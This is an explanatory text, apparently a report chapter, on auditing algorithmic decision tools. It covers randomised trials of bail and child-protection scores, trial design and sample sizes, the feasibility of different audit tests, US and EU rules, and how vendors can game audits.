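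Randomisation avoids this problem. Suppose 1,000 cases are randomly assigned to each group, and let N be the number of people in a group who would not reoffend if released on a signature. N is the same in both groups, apart from chance.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, reoffended | 200 | 170 |
| Released on a signature, did not reoffend | 500 | 480 |
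| Unnecessary bail | N − 500 | N − 480 |
| Total mistakes | N − 300 | N − 310 |

The tool would have prevented 10 mistakes, whatever N is. The method requires that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, a judge told defendants their scores and this frightened some of them into behaving.

In the real data, the tool did not significantly change the number of mistakes of either kind. The judge disagreed with its recommendation in about 30% of cases, and seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated bounds on what would have happened if the court had always followed the tool, and found that the court would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. They found that the judge's decisions are preferable to the tool's if an unnecessary demand for bail is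 at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. Below that ratio, the data are not enough to tell which decisions are preferable. The interim data cover first arrests and one judge, so other judges might use the tool better or worse.

The county ended randomization before it had any of these results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 the court would receive the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody. An organisation that commissions a trial should agree at the start what it will do until the results arrive, because once the tool is used in every case, there is no comparison group for later questions.

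### Child protection in Colorado

A trial in a Colorado county had more encouraging results, though the evidence is not very strong. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five social workers decides within minutes whether to investigate the family. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, gave teams a score from 1 to 20 for a random half of households. The score predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years, with an AUC of 0.76. It used the family's past contact with social services but not the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

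The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records instead of the agency's own files, which depend partly on whom the agency investigates. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower when workers had access to the score (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% (p = 0.068).

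Those p-values are close to the usual threshold. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the formula for combining them. Other formulas gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10. Grimon and Mills also report a 60% drop in the number of children with the worst records, but they had not planned that comparison, so a second trial should test it.

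The results for disadvantaged groups are less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. Gaps in harm between Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families all appeared to shrink by at least half, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Without the score, workers investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This difference largely disappeared when workers had the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, divided into groups as small as 23.

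Workers did not achieve these results by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports, the score did not raise that share, and families with high scores were no more likely to get a visit than before. But workers chose different children to investigate. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from searching through old files and directed their attention to what had changed in the family. The score predicted how much danger a child was in, and workers may have added their own judgment about where a visit would help. An auditor who measured only how often people agree with a model would have misjudged the Colorado tool, because outcomes there seem to have improved although decisions did not move towards the score. The same measure would have misjudged the Dane County tool, which shifted decisions without any visible effect on outcomes.

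### Randomising cases, people or sites

Both trials randomised cases, though Grimon and Mills kept each household in the same group throughout. Otherwise a family reported several times would probably have been in the group with the score at least once, and nobody could have compared families who had the score with families who never did. Researchers can instead randomise decision-makers or whole sites.

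| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Most precise for a given number of cases | The same people decide with and without the model, so habits carry over |
| Decision-makers | Shows what happens when someone uses the model all the time | Needs many decision-makers, who may share what they learn |
| Sites | Includes changes in staffing and routine, with little sharing between groups | Sites differ greatly, and there are usually few of them |

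The US Department of Education compared whole schools when it tested dropout warning systems in 73 schools with roughly 38,000 pupils. Perdomo and colleagues recount that about half the schools adopted a system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grades had not changed, and many schools had struggled to implement the system. Such difficulties are part of the effect of adopting a model, and a trial that randomised pupils within a school might have missed them.

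Habits matter because people change as they get used to a model. They may come to trust it too much, start ignoring its alerts, or learn when it is reliable. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision aids and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which an invented example with loan officers can illustrate:

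| Officer's experience | Mistakes per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Has never used the model | 20 |
| Is using it for the first time | 16 |
| Has used it for months and has it today | 18 |
| Has used it for months but does not have it today | 23 |

The immediate effect is 16 − 20, or four fewer mistakes. The habituation effect is 18 − 16, or two more, perhaps because officers stop checking the model's advice. These add up to the global effect of 18 − 20, or two fewer mistakes, which is what the lender can expect from using the model on every case. The skilling effect is 23 − 20, or three more mistakes, because officers who have relied on the model are worse at deciding without it.

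A trial that randomised cases could badly overstate the model's benefit. If having the model for half of their cases changes officers as much as having it for all of them, then after some months the trial would compare 18 mistakes per 100 cases with the model to 23 without it. The model would appear to prevent five mistakes per 100 cases instead of two, because using it had made officers worse at the cases they handled without it.

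Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers into four groups. One always has the model, one never does, one starts using it at different times, and one loses it at different times. The immediate effect for a given month is the difference between people who start that month and those who have never had the model. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the model and those who never had it. Because the design spreads decision-makers across many start and stop dates, its estimates are noisier. If the lender only wants the global effect, it can get a more precise estimate by giving the model to a random half of its officers throughout.

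### How many cases a trial needs

Trials of decision aids often need to be very large. Suppose a lender hopes that a model will cut the share of cases with a bad outcome from 10% to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.09, this is 7.85 × 0.1719 / 0.0001, or about 13,500 cases per group. Detecting an improvement of half a percentage point would require about 55,000 per group.

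Randomising officers takes more cases, because cases decided by the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per officer and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one officer's cases. With 100 cases per officer and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so the lender would need about 27,000 cases and 270 officers per group.

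The expected improvement should reflect how many decisions the model will change and how many of those changes will affect the outcome. In Dane County, suppose the tool had moved 13% of all defendants from signature bond to cash bail, as it did for those with a score of 5, and that cash bail deters 5% of people from offending. New offences would then have fallen by 0.13 × 0.05, or 0.65 percentage points. Detecting a fall of that size from 27% would take about 73,000 cases per group. An auditor can use this calculation before a trial begins to check whether it has little chance of detecting an improvement.

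Selective labels can also distort a trial if the auditor measures an outcome that exists only for applicants who got loans, such as the default rate. Suppose the lender approves everyone in one group of 1,000 applicants and uses the hour-only model to refuse night applicants in the other. If a default costs only €500, the lender earns less with the model than by lending to everyone, as in the earlier example, even though a smaller share of borrowers default. The auditor should compare an outcome that exists for every applicant, such as profit per application, with a refusal counting as zero.

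### What a trial leaves unknown about the model

A trial compares decisions made with and without the model, so two models that lead to the same decisions will get the same result whatever inputs they use. If a default costs €1,000, a trial in the lender's home town would show that the hour-only model beats lending to everyone. A model that used income and refused the same people would do equally well, so the trial could not show that the hour-only model, unlike the income model, would fail in the hospital town.

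A disappointing result is equally weak evidence about whether the model relies on causation or correlation. The Dane County tool might have used excellent predictors of reoffending and still changed nothing, because bail deters few people.

In Colorado, it is unclear whether the prediction itself made the difference, because a short summary of the family's history might have helped workers just as much. Including a third group of households, for whom workers saw such a summary but no score, would have tested this.

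The result also applies only to the model version tested in the trial. If the developers later retrain the model, the auditor has to run the new version on altered inputs to find out whether it still relies on the same features.

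## Which tests are feasible for a real decision system

Few auditors have the access, the time and enough cases to run every useful test on a model. An outsider may only be able to send made-up résumés to a hiring tool. A bank can inspect almost everything about its own credit model, but it can't observe how the people it refused would have repaid.

### What each test needs

The times below are rough and assume that the records already exist. If it takes a year to learn whether a borrower will repay, a test on new loans takes at least a year. Sample sizes for detecting a difference give an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists.

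| Test | Explained under | Needs | Time | Cases | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Changing inputs | Queries only | Days | 1,550 pairs, if one decision in eight changes and the changes split 60–40 | The output depends on the edited input |
| Importance scores | Finding inputs | Queries on realistic cases, plus outcomes for permutation importance | Days | About 1,000 | The model relies on these inputs |
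| Edits to internal activity | Changing internal states | Model internals | Weeks | Hundreds of inputs | The network uses this information |
| Selection rates | Outcomes across groups | Decisions and each person's group | Days | 360 per group, for rates of 30% and 40% | The groups get different results |
| Held-out tests and label shuffling | Overfitting and leakage | Training data, code and outcomes | Days to weeks | 1,000 held out, for a standard error of 0.03 in AUC | Predictions work on new cases from the same source |
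| External validation | Other places and times | Outcomes from several settings | Weeks | 1,000 at each of five or more sites | Predictions work at similar sites |
| Invariant causal prediction | Other places and times | Features and outcomes from several settings | Weeks | Hundreds to thousands per setting | The feature is a cause, if no common cause is missing |
| Adjustment for confounders | Existing records | Outcomes and all important confounders | Months | 21,000, for a margin of one percentage point | The feature is a cause, if no confounder is missing |
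| Regression discontinuity | Improving outcomes | Outcomes on both sides of a cut-off | Weeks | 7,100 near the cut-off, for an effect of 5 points | Crossing the cut-off changes outcomes for people near it |
| Randomised trial | Improving outcomes | Power to randomise, and outcomes | Months to years | 13,500 per group, for a fall from 10% to 9% | Using this version changes outcomes here |

Only one of the ten tests needs access to the model's internals, while six need data on outcomes. Drawing on a decade of audits by their organisation, Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) similarly conclude in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that evaluators mostly need to know what happened to the people a system scored. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats the ability to query a model as the minimum and notes that fuller access helps with some questions. For example, access to a language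 model's weights makes it easier to test whether further training can undo its safeguards.

### An outside auditor with a hiring tool

Suppose an auditor can send résumés to a hiring tool and read its recommendations, but cannot see its code or the employer's records. The auditor should first submit some résumés twice to measure noise, then submit matched pairs that differ only in the name. Next, the auditor can edit other suspected features, such as a gap in employment, one at a time. Importance scores computed on a varied set of realistic résumés may then point to inputs nobody suspected.

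This auditor cannot compare selection rates among the employer's real applicants. The best substitute is to ask applicants to donate their résumés and results, although donors may not be typical. Suppose the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, and rejected women are twice as likely to donate as everyone else. Only 17.6% of the women in the donated data will have been selected, so the ratio of women's to men's selection rates will appear to be 0.44 instead of 0.75. Recruiting donors before they hear back avoids this problem.

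If the employer hires in New York City, it may also have published selection rates by sex and race, as the city's law requires. But without records of how well people did the job, the auditor still cannot test whether the tool picks good workers.

### A bank with its own credit model

A bank's validation team can usually see the training data, the code and the outcomes of past loans. It should start with the log of models the developers tried, the date when each feature becomes available, and a test on loans made after the training period. A data leak would undermine every later result. The team can then check calibration by region and group, and use importance scores and matched pairs to find out which inputs matter. Estimating feature effects is worth the effort mainly for features that the bank uses to set terms or advise applicants.

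First, the bank cannot check the model's accuracy among the applicants it refused. It can cheaply calculate limits on that accuracy from how those people handled credit elsewhere. A better but more expensive substitute is to approve a random sample of people the model would refuse. If the bank gains €100 on each repaid loan and loses €1,000 on each default, as in the earlier example, approving 400 people with a 20% default rate would cost it €48,000 and measure that rate to within about 4 percentage points.

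Approving 400 people who narrowly miss the cut-off would cost only €12,800 if 12% of them defaulted, but the lender would learn nothing about riskier applicants. Defaulting also harms borrowers, so the sample should exclude anyone who clearly could not afford the loan.

### A hospital buying a risk score

A hospital that buys a risk score has its own patients' records but not the vendor's training data, so it cannot run even the first checks for overfitting and leakage. The best substitute is a silent test, in which the software scores patients but staff do not see the scores. The hospital then compares the scores with the patients' outcomes. Before the test, the vendor should state in writing what label the model predicts, where the training patients came from and when each input becomes available.

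The hospital should count only predictions made before doctors suspected the illness, because signs of their suspicion probably inflated the Epic sepsis score's accuracy. If 2% of patients develop the illness, 5,000 patients will include about 100 cases, enough to measure a detection rate of 70% to within 9 percentage points. If the score does well, the hospital can check its accuracy separately by sex and age group, run it on altered records if the vendor allows this, and then consider a trial.

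Auditors can use a hospital's own records to measure how a model's errors differ between groups. Eticas analysed 2,874 records from a hospital in Brazil that used Robot Laura, a system that warns staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right 67.9% of the time for men but only 39.3% for women. Across all ages, it predicted death for 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women, but only 17.4% of men and 12.3% of women died.

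They describe this over-prediction as a deliberate choice to avoid missing patients in danger. However, the hospital was already using the system, so some apparent false alarms may have been patients the warnings helped save. A silent test would avoid this ambiguity.

### When nobody can randomise

Randomising a treatment is unethical when there is good evidence that one option is better. It may be unlawful when everyone who meets set criteria has a right to the benefit. These objections are often weaker for a trial that randomises whether staff see a score, as in Dane County and Colorado, because staff still decide what to do. An organisation that cannot run even that kind of trial has three other options.

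**Staged roll-out.** Suppose five hospital wards start using a score in April and five others in July. Between the first and second quarters, emergency transfers to intensive care fall from 8% to 6% of patients in the early wards and from 9% to 8% in the others. The estimated effect is (6 − 8) − (8 − 9), or a fall of one percentage point. This assumes that, without the score, the transfer rate would have changed by the same amount in both sets of wards. Choosing the order at random makes the roll-out a randomised trial in which every ward eventually gets the score, but with only ten wards the two sets may still differ by chance.

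If a computer offers extra help to everyone above a fixed cut-off score, the hospital can use a regression discontinuity, as in the study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings. It should first check that staff are not changing inputs to move patients over the cut-off. If 500 patients score just above it and only 300 just below, someone may be doing this, and the comparison is unreliable.

Many organisations give each case to whoever is on duty, which makes the assignment of cases to staff nearly random. Suppose one loan officer grants payment holidays to 60% of struggling borrowers and another to 40%, and 9% of the first officer's borrowers default compared with 10% of the second's. Dividing the 1-point difference in default rates by 0.20, the difference in the share of borrowers granted holidays, suggests that a holiday lowers the risk of default by 5 percentage points. This instrumental-variable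 estimate covers only borrowers whose treatment depends on which officer they get. It assumes that the more generous officer would grant a holiday to everyone the stricter one would, and that the officers do not differ in other ways that affect repayment, such as how often they phone borrowers. Detecting the 1-point difference in defaults would take about 13,500 cases per officer, so an organisation would usually have to pool many officers.

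### What the rules require

US bank guidance, New York City's hiring law and the accuracy and data duties in the EU's AI Act do not require an organisation to test whether any feature causes the outcome or whether using the model improves anyone's results.

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a shorter document known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts:

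- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewing the model's design, assumptions and choice of data.
- **Outcomes analysis:** comparing the model's outputs with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** checking whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

The guidance also mentions tests on new samples and later periods and advises banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. A validator reviewing conceptual soundness could reasonably ask why the hour of application should predict default, but the guidance does not call for an estimate of the hour's effect.

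SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a language model that reads loan applications, although banks should still decide what controls such systems need. It is also unenforceable, and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as binding. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announced plans to request information about banks' use of AI.

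New York City's Local Law 144 is binding but narrower. DCWP (2023), the city's consumer and worker protection agency, explains that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also make information about the audit public and notify candidates. Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, the auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, then divides each by the highest rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The rules set no minimum ratio, such as the four-fifths rule's 0.8, and don't require a test of accuracy.

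The city's rules also do not require a margin of error. One of the city's worked examples includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median, giving a ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored lower, the ratio would have been 0.67. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men are 2.4% of the 168 applicants, too large a share to leave out. The other worked example pools applicants from several employers, which can hide or create gaps.

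Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that fewer than 5% of covered employers published an audit, though outsiders cannot easily tell which employers use a covered tool. Enforcement may become stricter, since the agency now has more money and staff, a new analytics division and a growing interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

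The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting and credit-scoring tools as high-risk. *Article 15* requires such systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state their accuracy and how it is measured. Developers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. Article 10 sets quality standards for training, validation and test data, and requires developers to look for and correct harmful biases.

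The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties:

| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

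The same regulation lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. This could help auditors who lack the data to compare groups. The meaning of "appropriate" accuracy is still unclear. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the technical standards, on quality management.

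### Who gets to audit

In many countries, no rule requires an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade. Under a stricter definition, the number is roughly 10 to 15. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector.

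Eticas argues that the main obstacle is money, because no law or major funder requires independent audits and so few people pay for them. Auditors also struggle to get access. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but the authorities refused to let it examine the system. Eticas has an interest in this argument because it sells such audits, and it may have missed some published by others. But *Research Trends, Linguistic and Geographical Disparities in the Algorithm Audits* (2024), a review of 176 audit studies of online platforms, also found that they focused heavily on Western countries and English-language data.

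Even a completed audit may remain secret. Eticas examined a system in an unnamed Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers tried five possible labels and chose entry into a programme for children separated from their families because it was the easiest to predict. The model had an AUC of 0.94, but at the alert threshold it missed 27% of the children who entered the programme.

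AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the outcome's rarity inflated it here. Rarity does lower the share of alerts that are correct. If 3 in 1,000 children enter the programme and the system flags the top 5%, only about one alert in 23 is correct. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Auditors should therefore agree on publication before they start.

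Internal teams usually have better access than outside auditors but less independence. Diakopoulos suggests calling a product team's check of its own work an evaluation rather than an audit. SR 26-2 recommends reviewers with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Privacy law, secrecy and commercial interests often prevent outsiders from obtaining the data they need, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* explains. As a compromise, the auditor can write the analysis code and watch the organisation run it on its own computers, so that personal records never leave the organisation.

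Auditors can sometimes find problems without full access. Eticas carried out 13 lighter assessments in Africa and Asia with the developers' cooperation, and found risks worth fixing in every system. But developers who fixed them gained no certificate or advantage in winning contracts, so following the advice depended largely on goodwill.

### Audits that developers learn to pass

A test becomes less informative once developers can prepare for it. A vendor that expects auditors to swap names can delete names before scoring résumés. The name itself then has no effect, but the tool may still favour internships done mostly by people from one group. Auditors should keep their edits secret and change them from year to year.

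Vendors can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a tool selects 40% of one group and 30% of another, a true ratio of 0.75. An audit of 400 people from each group has about a 25% chance of finding a ratio of at least 0.8. A vendor that commissions five such audits on separate samples has about a 77% chance of getting at least one with that result. The auditor should therefore choose the sample and publish the number of earlier audits.

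A tool might treat an auditor's queries differently from real applications, for example if hundreds of nearly identical résumés arrive from one account. Mixing the test résumés with ordinary ones and sending them from several accounts makes them harder to recognise. An auditor who has records of past decisions can also resubmit some of those applications. If many of the decisions change, the vendor may have given the auditor a different version from the one the employer uses.
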